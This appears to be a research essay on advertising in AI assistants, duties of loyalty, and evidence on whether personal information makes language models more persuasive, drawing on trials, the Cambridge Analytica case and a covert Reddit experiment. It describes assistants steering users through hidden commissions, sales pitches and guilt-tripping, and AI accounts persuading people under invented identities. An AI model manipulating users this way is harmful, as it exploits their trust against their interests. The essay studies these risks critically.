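The business has grown quickly. By 31 August 2026 it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year and operating in more than 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In most campaigns by then, advertisers paid by the click or bid for outcomes such as purchases. They could also use "custom audiences", which usually means groups of people the advertiser has chosen in advance. OpenAI had promised guardrails against narrow targeting in February, and it has not explained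 in these announcements how custom audiences fit with that promise. It also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

### Other assistants, and a company that declined

Other AI assistants carried advertising before ChatGPT did. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist write that the AI search company Perplexity began experimenting with advertising in 2024 and that Microsoft's Copilot followed a few months later. Google's AI Mode for search and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, also carry advertisements. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see on its other services, such as Instagram.

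Commissions give a company a stake in the purchase. When OpenAI introduced buying inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on completed sales and said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. Schneier and his co-author ask how a user planning a holiday could tell whether an assistant recommended a hotel chain on its merits or because the chain pays for each mention. They report that even before OpenAI began testing advertisements, many ChatGPT users believed its answers included paid placements. Those users had no way to check this belief, which may well have been wrong.

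In the same essay, Schneier and his co-author attribute the problem to the priorities of the companies that own these systems. They think the technology itself could be wonderful. They cite Google as a precedent, which has earned more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001. They think its search engine now serves the company's needs better than its users', with paid results that are sometimes hard to tell from ordinary ones. Among other remedies, they want governments to fund publicly run models, whose operators would have no advertisers to please.

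Anthropic has declined to put advertising in Claude. *Claude is a space to think* promises that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, it argues, an assistant without advertising would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one that depends on advertising would also have to consider whether the conversation offered a chance to sell something. Anthropic objects even to ads kept separate from the answers, because they give a company a reason to keep people chatting when the most useful conversation may be a short one.

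It also argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company has built its revenue targets around them. OpenAI's first eight months of advertising partly support this. The data used to match ads to users and the tools for advertisers both grew, although OpenAI had mentioned personalisation from the start and has not weakened its promise about answers. Anthropic sells subscriptions and business contracts, so it has a commercial reason to contrast itself with companies that sell advertising. It has not ruled out changing its own policy, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it does.

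Removing advertisements eliminates one conflict of interest but leaves others. An airline that builds its own assistant on a paid model still has vouchers to promote. Subscription companies also want to keep their subscribers, and Bogen's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* explains how personal information helps them do so. Language models are much alike, so users can easily switch to a better one, but an assistant that has learned a great deal about someone is harder to leave.

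### A duty of loyalty

The law deals with advisers' divided interests by making some advisers fiduciaries, people who must put another person's interests ahead of their own. In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" for the people whose data they hold. Lange applies the idea to AI assistants that people use over weeks or months. He argues that a company can take on this duty by how it designs a product, even if its terms of service deny it. In his view, an assistant built to seem attentive and concerned for the user invites the user to rely on it, so the company owes the user loyalty.

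Other critics see this friendly manner as the danger. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) is named for a situation in which people trust an AI agent that appears supportive but pursues goals at odds with theirs. Erickson lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance among the resulting harms. Trust makes a conflict of interest more dangerous because people examine a friend's advice less closely than a salesperson's. Lange would hold companies to the impression of friendship they create.

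Lange argues that a company can breach its duty without harming anyone. He compares it to a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from. She has done wrong even if the investment does well, because the client was entitled to a judgement free of her interests. The airline's assistant would fail this test even with customers who saw through its pitch and took the refund. This resembles the earlier argument that unused power can wrong a person, but Lange's argument requires someone to be making decisions under a conflict of interest, not just holding a profile.

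Under fiduciary law, companies must eliminate such a conflict if they can. Otherwise they must neutralise it, so that it does not affect their judgement, and if they can do neither they must stop the activity. Anthropic eliminates one conflict by refusing advertising, and OpenAI tries to neutralise it by separating advertisements from answers. Lange thinks neutralising is harder for AI assistants than for financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is distinct from her advice, while a developer may train its assistant on measures of the same engagement that brings in its revenue. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent, which would address part of this worry, but users cannot check this. Lange proposes independent reviews of how companies train their assistants, and records of why they made each decision that affects users.

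He also concedes that loyalty would not solve everything. Models learn to flatter people because human raters reward agreement during training, however the company makes its money. He addresses such failures through a separate duty of care, under which a company must watch for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice. To do that, it would have to observe its users more closely, which anyone who regards knowledge of a person as power over them would count as a drawback.

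### Shareholders and free users

In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that a company's directors answer to shareholders, who want profit, and that a company that profits by selling access to its users can hardly put those users first. Lange mentions two further objections from this debate, that courts would struggle to enforce such duties across so many users and that the comforting label might prevent stronger measures, such as limits on the business model.

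Having shareholders does not prevent a company from being a fiduciary. Trust companies have owners and still owe loyalty to their clients, and their directors must seek profit within that limit. But a trust company can support itself on client fees, whereas an advertising business earns its money from the conflict of interest itself. A strict duty of loyalty would forbid much of that business, and a weak one would let the company call itself loyal while changing little. Lange responds by claiming less than Balkin did. He applies the duty only to assistants that people come to rely on, and offers it as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

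If Khan and Pozen are right, requiring companies to be loyal to their users may not work, but the conflict of interest may still be the source of the danger. Their argument implies that some companies cannot be loyal while they earn money as they do. People who blame the conflict of interest could accept that and call for those companies to earn money in a different way.

OpenAI argues that charging users instead of showing advertisements would shut many of them out. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and advertising helps to pay for the free version. A student who cannot afford a subscription may be better off with a good assistant and labelled advertisements than with a worse assistant or none. OpenAI also lets free users turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation. Anthropic addresses the same problem by continuing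 to improve the smaller models behind its free service, and may offer cheaper subscriptions.

Under OpenAI's arrangement, people who can pay for a more expensive plan get an assistant without advertisements, while people who cannot must choose between advertisements and a more limited service. People with less money are therefore more likely to see advertisements chosen using what they have disclosed. The argument from free access is still a reasonable defence of labelled advertisements that are kept separate from the answers, but it is a much weaker defence of commissions that users cannot see, because users who do not know about a commission have not agreed to pay for the service that way.

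## The view that knowing the user mostly helps, and that the fear is overdrawn

A free assistant with advertisements is only worth defending if its advice is good, and developers argue that good advice depends on knowing who is asking. Many users seem to agree, since they volunteer details about themselves. People who hold this view accept that keeping a profile of the user carries some risk, but they think the help outweighs it and that users can limit the risk through their settings.

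Some persuasion researchers are also fairly calm, but for a different reason. They doubt that personal information makes people much easier to steer. A person can hold this view without believing that knowing the user helps, and vice versa. A sceptic about persuasion might see little use in personalised advice, and a developer might think a profile very useful but also very dangerous in the wrong hands.

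### The same question with and without the facts

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading models with questions about money and health that included no personal details. When asked whether to invest a small inheritance or save it, a model first recommended putting the full amount in a high-yield savings account while the user decided. It then suggested building an emergency fund, paying off any debt that charged more than about 7% or 8%, and investing the rest. Most people could safely follow this advice.

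The researchers then considered the reply as advice to James, an invented delivery driver with two children, an irregular income of $18,000 a year, no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt. If he inherited $3,500 and put it in savings at 4%, he would earn $140 in a year but pay $700 in interest on a card that charges 20%, leaving him $560 worse off than if he had paid off the card at once. The reply did suggest paying off expensive debt, but only after the advice to save everything, and it went on to discuss Treasury bills and retirement accounts. An adviser who knew about the card could have told him to pay it off first and keep anything left over for emergencies.

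In another case, a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia asked how to lose weight without a gym. The reply recommended eating a little less and weighing in once or twice a week, which could trigger a relapse. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, a 2025 paper on user-specific safety, defines such replies as safe for the general population but risky for a particular group.

Kempermann and colleagues had a language model score each reply for safety from 1 to 7, first without the user's profile and then with it. For the most vulnerable users, the average score fell from about 5 to about 3. Part of that drop may come from the scoring instructions, which allowed the model to deduct a point for vulnerable users when it had their profiles. No human experts checked the scores.

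A second experiment gives developers better evidence, because the judge followed the same instructions throughout. When the researchers included as many as five facts about the user in the question, such as income and debts, the average score for vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4. The facts people said they would be likely to mention helped about as much as the facts professionals considered most relevant.

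### Whether people end up better off

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They scored 5,657 health conversations with ChatGPT in which the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat. About a quarter of the conversations that a language model rated low-risk in isolation became high-risk when it was given the user's history. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. Fasting or heavy lifting may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery.

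This suggests that an assistant could help people a great deal by using what it knows about them. But in the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually disclosed the crucial fact already, and ChatGPT had adapted its tone and content without adding a warning. Some of the conversations date from before ChatGPT had memory, so the model could not always have seen the earlier disclosure. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how personal context can also lead models to mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one.

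Few trials measure what happens to people afterwards. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, report one with 770 high-school students in Taipei, who spent five months learning to program in Python. All had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. For half, software chose each practice problem according to its estimate of what the student had mastered, based on their attempts, code edits and conversations with the tutor. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

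In a written exam without AI, the students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Beginners gained more, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Extra time on the platform seems to explain nearly all of the benefit, although both groups completed about the same number of problems. Keeping students engaged probably helped them here, though critics of advertising worry about products that keep people engaged. The software relied mainly on information about coursework and a survey at the start.

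Results in health are mixed. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, includes a year-long trial of an app that sent daily personalised notifications. About one in eight users lost at least 4% of their weight and exercised for at least 150 minutes a week, the same proportion as in a programme with human coaches. The app's programme was completed by 64% of participants, compared with 50% for the coached programme. However, because the trial compared software with human coaches, it cannot show how much the personal information contributed.

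*Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health*, another review, describes a less successful trial among 333 people with uncontrolled high blood pressure. After six months, an app with tailored coaching had not lowered blood pressure significantly more than a tracking app with home monitoring, but the coaching app's users had become more confident that they could control their blood pressure.

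Other studies rate the answers themselves. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) reports that a health assistant gave significantly better answers when it had predictions based on data from the user's wearable device. But ratings can favour personalisation by definition, as in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026), where the scoring guide gives low marks to any answer that is safe but entirely generic.

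Users may also like being remembered even if it doesn't get them better advice. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, some participants used a version with memory and smart-ring data. About four in ten of them praised those features in their comments. They tended to feel better understood but did not rate the recommendations as better.

### Whether consent and control are enough

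Developers can also argue that the decision belongs to the user. OpenAI told users on its help page in early 2026, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." Someone with a chronic illness may want an assistant to remember it rather than explain it in every conversation, and a regulator who restricted memory would override that sensible choice. Advertising trackers rarely showed people what they had collected, whereas the main assistants let users read at least part of what is stored about them, correct it, delete it or switch memory off.

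*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) compares that statement with 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory, of which users had directly requested fewer than 5%. This is close to the share Dash and colleagues found. OpenAI discloses the practice in its documentation, which, as Dash and colleagues quote it, says that ChatGPT may save useful details without the user needing to ask. So in practice, users mostly exercise control by undoing what the software has already done.

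A user who never opens the memory settings may be happy with them, or may not know they exist. These studies counted requests to save something, and the companies do not appear to publish how many people edit their memories, delete them or turn the feature off. Research on pensions gives some reason to doubt that inaction means approval. Employers who enrol staff automatically get much higher participation than those who ask staff to sign up, although staff are equally free to choose in both cases.

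Users also need to see what an assistant has stored about them in order to manage it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial AI agents, finds current controls limited because memory is on by default and systems store more than they show. It recommends a short notice whenever an assistant saves something, stating the type of information, the purpose and how long the company will keep it. More sensitive memories would require consent, a PIN or some other restriction.

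Most of these controls cover what an assistant stores, but people may care more about how it uses the information. Sampson and Bogen give the example of a user who discloses a health condition to ask about symptoms, but does not want the disclosure to influence advertisements or answers on other subjects. OpenAI's separate setting for personalised advertisements gives users some of this control. Sampson and Bogen also think it is unrealistic to expect people to make such choices across dozens or hundreds of services.

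If developers are right about the benefits, switching memory off has drawbacks too. In the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, vulnerable users gained the most from mentioning their circumstances, so they would probably lose the most by leaving them out.

### What Cambridge Analytica claimed, and what investigators found

Sceptics about persuasion often point to Cambridge Analytica, whose reputation for controlling voters rested largely on its own marketing. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, built a Facebook personality quiz app that about 300,000 people used. The app collected data about them and their friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. Kogan predicted people's personalities from their Facebook "likes", and his company supplied data on about 30 million American voters to Cambridge Analytica's parent group. The group advertised that it had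 more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults.

Critics accused Cambridge Analytica of using people's data without their consent in the 2016 American presidential election and the Brexit referendum, according to the BBC's *Cambridge Analytica 'not involved' in Brexit referendum, says watchdog*. The firm collapsed after the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, began investigating. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that the firm had played no part in the referendum beyond some initial enquiries.

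The letter also describes technology much more ordinary than the firm's marketing suggested. The figure of 5,000 data points appeared to be exaggerated. The firm had up to 3,000 pieces of consumer data on some people, but its psychological inventories contained about ten data points per person. It mostly used standard, freely available software. Its models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff also expressed scepticism in internal messages.

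None of this cleared the firm. The ICO criticised the firm's handling of data and fined Facebook £500,000, and the firm's boss, Alexander Nix, was banned from serving as a company director for seven years. Lucas (2020), a former MP, objected in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* to reading the letter as an exoneration, and wrote that the ICO had confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Donald Trump's election. The letter describes that use only as suspected.

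The ICO investigated how the firm handled data but did not measure whether its advertisements changed any votes. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist who studies campaign data, told a US Senate committee in 2018 that he doubted the firm had manipulated voters in a way that affected the election. The case gives little support to claims that psychological targeting is powerful, but it does not show that targeting can never work.

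### Why targeting might add little

A simple calculation shows why sceptics expect small gains. Suppose a campaign can appeal to either hope or fear, and half the population responds better to each. An appeal persuades 12 in 100 of the people it suits and 8 in 100 of those it doesn't. A campaign that sends everyone the same appeal therefore persuades 10 in 100. One that chooses the appeal for each person would persuade 12 in 100 if its profiles were always right, but only 10.8 if they were right 70% of the time. Most of the effect comes from having a decent argument, since even an appeal that doesn't suit people persuades 8 in 100 of them.

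If people differ less in what persuades them, profiles add even less. With success rates of 11 and 9 instead of 12 and 8, the same profiles would help persuade only 0.4 more people in 100. Sceptics think this is closer to reality, because a large saving or a serious side effect matters to almost everyone. Profiles are also often wrong. The smart ring in *MEM-STRESS* sometimes recorded runs as swimming, and the chatbot told one participant that they had slept badly when the ring had scored their sleep highly.

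These arguments are strongest when a firm relies on personality traits it has guessed from someone's behaviour. An assistant often has better information. The airline customer said that money was tight, which bore directly on the decision, so the assistant did not need to guess at the customer's personality. Unlike an advertisement, an assistant can also try a different approach when the first one fails. And a small average effect could include a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

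### Steering people towards what is good for them

Rational persuasion and manipulation differ in their methods. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) explains that Google DeepMind also distinguishes them by their results, with beneficial persuasion helping people make choices in their own interest and harmful manipulation tricking them into harmful ones. In King's example, one model gives a person the facts to make a well-informed healthcare decision, while another uses fear to push the person into a decision that damages their health.

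In practice, a good method does not always go with a good result. A true but selective argument for a longer loan can leave the borrower worse off. An assistant can also use emotional pressure to get someone to do what is good for them.

Suppose James wants to spend $500 of his inheritance on a trip with his children. The assistant could point out that leaving $500 on his credit card will cost him about $100 a year in interest, and let him decide. Or it could ask what kind of father takes a holiday while his family is in debt. Both replies push him towards paying down the card, as many financial advisers would recommend. Making him feel guilty might work better, and in a year he might even be glad the assistant did it.

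Defenders of such steering can argue that an assistant has to mention something first, so it may as well start with whatever would do the user most good. People also ask to be pressured. For example, a smoker might tell an assistant to mention their daughter whenever they want a cigarette. The reminder is emotional, but the smoker chose both the goal and the method and can stop the reminders at any time.

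James made no such request. The assistant would also be assuming that $100 a year matters more than the trip, and James is better placed to judge that. Akbulut and colleagues, whose study King's post presents, count manipulation as a harm in itself, so they would have reason to object to guilt-tripping him. A reasonable test for most cases seems to be whether the user set the goal and knows the method. This test is too strict for emergencies, since few people would object to an assistant pressing someone in danger to call for help.

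### When the benefit and the lever are the same fact

Critics can accept all the evidence of benefit and still worry, because a fact that improves the advice may also give someone leverage over the user. If James has card debt, an honest adviser who knows about it can tell him to pay it off first, but a lender who knows can try to sell him an expensive consolidation loan.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella want safety checks to take account of each user's profile, but they acknowledge that a company would then have to read and keep more health information, which could enable surveillance. They suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire, or remain under the user's control.

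The Taipei software and the reworded questions in the study by Dash and colleagues also suggest that assistants could often manage with less information. James's assistant does need to know about his card debt, because its advice depends on it. If it forgot the debt after a week, no lender could exploit that knowledge a month later. But forgetting would not have helped the airline customer, who received the sales pitch in the same conversation.

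## Does personal information make an assistant more persuasive?

To test whether personal information makes an assistant more persuasive, researchers give a language model details about some of the people it writes to but not others, then compare how much the two groups change their views. Early trials had conflicting results. In the largest trial, from 2025, personal information made the model slightly more persuasive, and telling it to supply plenty of facts had about five times as large an effect.

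### Advertisements matched to personality

The early results that worried people most came from advertising. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, using OpenAI models that are now long out of date. In the first, the researchers asked the model for one iPhone advertisement aimed at an enthusiastic extravert and another aimed at someone reserved and quiet. They asked 120 people which advertisement worked better on them, and gave them a personality questionnaire. Extraverts tended to prefer the extravert's advertisement. There were similar matches for openness and conscientiousness, but none for agreeableness.

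Later studies in the series had mixed results. Appeals for climate action worked better on people who shared the moral value invoked, such as fairness or loyalty, though not for every value. Exercise messages that the model had matched to people's motives showed no reliable advantage.

Most of these studies measured what people thought of a message, which is easier to change than what they do. In one study, people said they would pay about $33 more for the phone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. But everyone in that study saw several advertisements and could compare them. In a stricter follow-up, each of 320 people saw only one iPhone advertisement and one climate speech. They still rated the matched messages as more effective, but they were not significantly more willing to spend or donate money.

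The same pattern of better ratings appears in research on political advertising. For *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, researchers had a language model score how well each of ten real Facebook advertisements would suit people who are open to new experiences. In samples of 440 and 804 people, participants found an advertisement more persuasive when its score was close to their own openness score. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) also reports an advantage for political advertisements tailored to personality.

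### Political messages written with and without a profile

Microtargeting means tailoring a message to an individual or a narrow group. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested it on 8,587 Americans using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. For most participants, it received one to nine of their facts and was told to use them without mentioning them. Some participants read a generic message written without personal information, others read one tailored to somebody unlike them, and a control group read nothing.

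The table shows how much each kind of message raised support for its position, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

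Tailored messages did slightly worse than generic ones on average, although the difference could be due to chance. The generic message was clearly better on China and NATO. The tailored message beat the generic one on digital privacy, but so did the message written for the wrong person, which suggests that the personal facts were not responsible. GPT-4 was also no more persuasive with nine facts about a reader than with one.

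Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments for these policies may appeal to almost everyone. GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe. Or it may reduce each group to its most common opinion, so the message seems stereotyped to the reader. Teeny and Matz, who had worked together on the advertising studies, cautioned against treating the result as conclusive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed, since they had tested one model with one style of instruction, and they expected other experiments to find some advantage.

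*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies on controversial issues in which neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. These results give little support to the idea that tailoring works better in a conversation than in a single message.

### The debates with GPT-4

The figure people quote most often in favour of personalisation comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which people debated live online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic demographic information about the person it was arguing with. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of the study covering 820 people, reports that those who debated GPT-4 when it had this information had 81.7% higher odds of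 moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated another human.

An 81.7% increase in the odds of persuading someone is a smaller percentage increase in the number of people persuaded. For example, if human debaters win over 40 people in 100, the odds are 2 to 3, and raising them by 81.7% means winning over about 55 in 100. That would still be a large effect from a few facts such as someone's age and education.

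However, the comparison changes two things at once, replacing a human with GPT-4 and adding the personal information. GPT-4 without the information had 21.3% higher odds than the human debaters, a gap that chance could easily produce. Dividing GPT-4's odds ratio with the information by its odds ratio without it suggests that the information raised GPT-4's own odds by about 50%. This is a rough estimate, since the 95% range for the advantage of GPT-4 with the information over human debaters runs from 26% to 161%. The same information did not measurably help human debaters.

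The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, and later work has sometimes overstated what it shows. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) claims a consensus that personalisation is decisive. It cites an 81.2% increase over a persuader without personal data but does not mention that this persuader was a human.

### The largest trials

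*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, enough to measure even a very small effect. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 707 political issues and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, which typically lasted nine minutes.

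The researchers tried three ways of giving a model personal information:

- They added the person's starting opinion, and the person's own written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with personal details. These included the starting opinion and explanation, along with facts such as age, gender, education, party and trust in AI.
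- They trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies, and in half of the conversations it could use the same details to choose.

Together, these methods moved people 0.43 points further than the same models did without personal information. The 95% range was 0.22 to 0.64, so the effect is probably real, but no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for roughly a twentieth of the total.

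Other changes made much more difference. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 2.29 points further than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The emphasis on facts also reduced accuracy. The share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to argue with information.

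Two of the strategies that did worse than the simple instruction depend on understanding the other person. In deep canvassing, the model draws out the person's views and listens before it argues. In moral reframing, it connects its argument to the person's core values. This is further evidence that models gained little from adapting to the individual, at least on political questions.

However, the models without a profile still had some information about each person, because they could read and respond to what the person wrote during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a nine-minute conversation, and the total effect of having information about a person could be larger.

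### Trials in 2026

Results for donation appeals are less consistent. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not the first. Messages personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both, perhaps because readers could tell the appeal was meant for somebody else. Tailoring can also make replies to hostile posts online more persuasive, according to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026).

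The best-known persuasion study of 2026 did not experimentally vary how much the persuader knew about the other person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI models with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, a conversation with a model increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser by about 7.

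The study still suggests where the models' advantage comes from. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more checkable claims per conversation also changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, open questions or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts. A model can evidently be very persuasive to a complete stranger, which is a danger separate from information leverage.

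*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). It cannot show whether personal information makes a model more persuasive, because only one of the seven studies, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, gave a model such information. Hölbling and colleagues say this subject needs more research.

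### The experiment on Reddit

Nearly all of these participants were paid volunteers who knew they were in a study. The University of Zurich researchers, however, experimented on Reddit users without their knowledge. Their AI accounts posted arguments under invented identities in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the arguments were generic, and others drew on characteristics that a model had inferred from the users' old posts.

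The users had not consented, and after the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish it. The only available figures, preliminary ones from a draft, suggested that the AI accounts changed minds several times as often as human commenters, and that personalised arguments did only slightly better than generic ones. No journal has reviewed these figures, and some of the effect may have come from the accounts' invented identities. The figures are at most weak support for the large British trials' findings.

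### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. The advertising studies mostly asked people how persuasive a message was, while the political trials measured whether opinions changed. These measures can give different results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes charity experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected how much people trusted it and how empathetic they found it, but had no consistent effect on their donations.

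Sceptics point out that tailoring adds little when people respond alike, which may also explain some of the conflict. Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a population contains three equal groups, and each has one argument that suits it best. In the first case, their own group's argument persuades people 60% of the time, and each of the other two persuades them 20% of the time. In the second case, the rates are 30% and 26%.

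| What the persuader does | Groups differ a lot (60% and 20%) | Groups differ a little (30% and 26%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same argument | 33% | 27.3% |
| Tailors, and picks the right argument half the time | 40% | 28% |
| Tailors, and always picks the right argument | 60% | 30% |
| Always picks a wrong argument | 20% | 26% |

The first figure in the table is the average of 60, 20 and 20, because a single argument suits only one group in three. When the groups differ a lot, perfect tailoring nearly doubles the persuader's success, but tailoring that is right only half the time adds less than 7 points. When they differ a little, even perfect tailoring adds less than 3 points. A persuader who guesses at random is right a third of the time, and so does as well as one who never tailors.

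The calculation also shows why the choice of comparison matters. Most of the studies by Matz and colleagues compared messages that matched the reader with messages that suited the opposite type of person. In the first case, that comparison would show a 40-point gap (60% versus 20%), although the gain over a single message for everyone is only 27 points. The rest of the gap is the harm done by a bad match. Hackenburg and Margetts avoided this problem by including a generic message.

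In a long conversation, a persuader may not need to choose between arguments. If a model gives all three arguments and each person responds to the one that suits them, it could approach 60% without any personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention this as a possible reason why making more claims works. It would also explain why a profile adds so little to a model that already supplies dozens of facts.

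Finally, researchers mean different things by personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) sets out three kinds of tailoring: signalling to people that a message is meant for them, giving them information about themselves, and choosing content that fits their situation. Hackenburg and Margetts ruled out most of the first two when they told GPT-4 not to mention the personal information it had. The airline's assistant openly cited the customer's tight budget. An experiment in which the model has to hide personal information may underestimate how much that information helps a real assistant persuade.

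How a model receives the information could also matter. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an earlier finding that users preferred models trained on their preferences to models whose instructions only included facts about them. But that finding is about what people like, and Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found only small persuasive gains from either approach.

### Short profiles and long histories

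Most of these trials gave the model a few answers from a questionnaire and then measured opinions on public issues. An assistant with memory may use months of private conversation to influence a decision about the user's own life. We can therefore learn little from the trials about the situation that most worries critics of these systems.

The evidence so far does not suggest that more information would make the effect much larger. GPT-4 was no more persuasive with nine facts about a person than with one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also gave their models each person's own reasons for their opinion, which are more useful than demographics, and still found an effect of less than a point. In early tests, Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT used a fuller personality profile badly, adding one trait after another instead of combining them. Newer models may no longer have this problem.

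A stronger reason to expect larger effects is that people's circumstances differ more, and matter more, in private decisions than on public issues. Two people who disagree about NATO can find the same argument convincing. But the user who dreaded the last week of every month had a particular reason to want low loan payments, and an argument about that week would mean little to someone with savings. Personal decisions may resemble the first column of the table, and public issues may be closer to the second. This is plausible, but these trials cannot confirm it.

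Some experiments have come closer to such decisions. Researchers at MIT varied both the profile and the hidden goal of an assistant. Akbulut and colleagues tested influence on financial and health choices with 10,101 people, and some tasks had participants commit money. However, the researchers varied the model's instructions between conditions, not the information it had about the participant.

A long history may also change how much people trust an assistant. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. An assistant that remembers its user may have a similar advantage. An assistant that someone uses every day could also repeat its arguments. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later,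 the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but nobody had repeated the argument in the meantime.

### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would recruit people who have used an assistant for months and are willing to share what it has stored about them. Researchers would tell participants that the assistant might try to influence them, without saying in which direction. Each would then make a small but real decision, such as whether to take $40 today or $55 in three months. The right choice differs from person to person, depending partly on their finances and worries.

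For each participant, researchers would choose at random which option the assistant promotes. They would also choose at random what it can see:

- nothing about the participant beyond the current conversation
- a short questionnaire profile, as in the existing trials
- the participant's full history with their usual assistant
- an invented history of similar length

Every condition would use the same model and instructions, including the emphasis on facts that worked best in the political trials, so personal information would have to improve on the strongest generic approach available. The main result would be the share of people who take the promoted option when the assistant has their full history, minus the share who take it when the assistant knows nothing about them. Comparing the full history with the questionnaire would show whether months of conversation make the assistant more persuasive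 than a short profile does. The invented history would show whether the facts have to be true of the person.

Trust is harder to separate from knowledge, because people may follow an assistant that remembers them regardless of how it uses what it knows. Researchers could add a group whose assistant recalls only harmless details, such as a pet's name, and has no access to anything relevant to the financial decision. If that group's decisions shifted as much as those of people whose full history was available, familiarity would explain the effect better than any skill at exploiting private facts. Researchers could also have participants make a second decision some months later, to test whether the influence lasts or grows with use.

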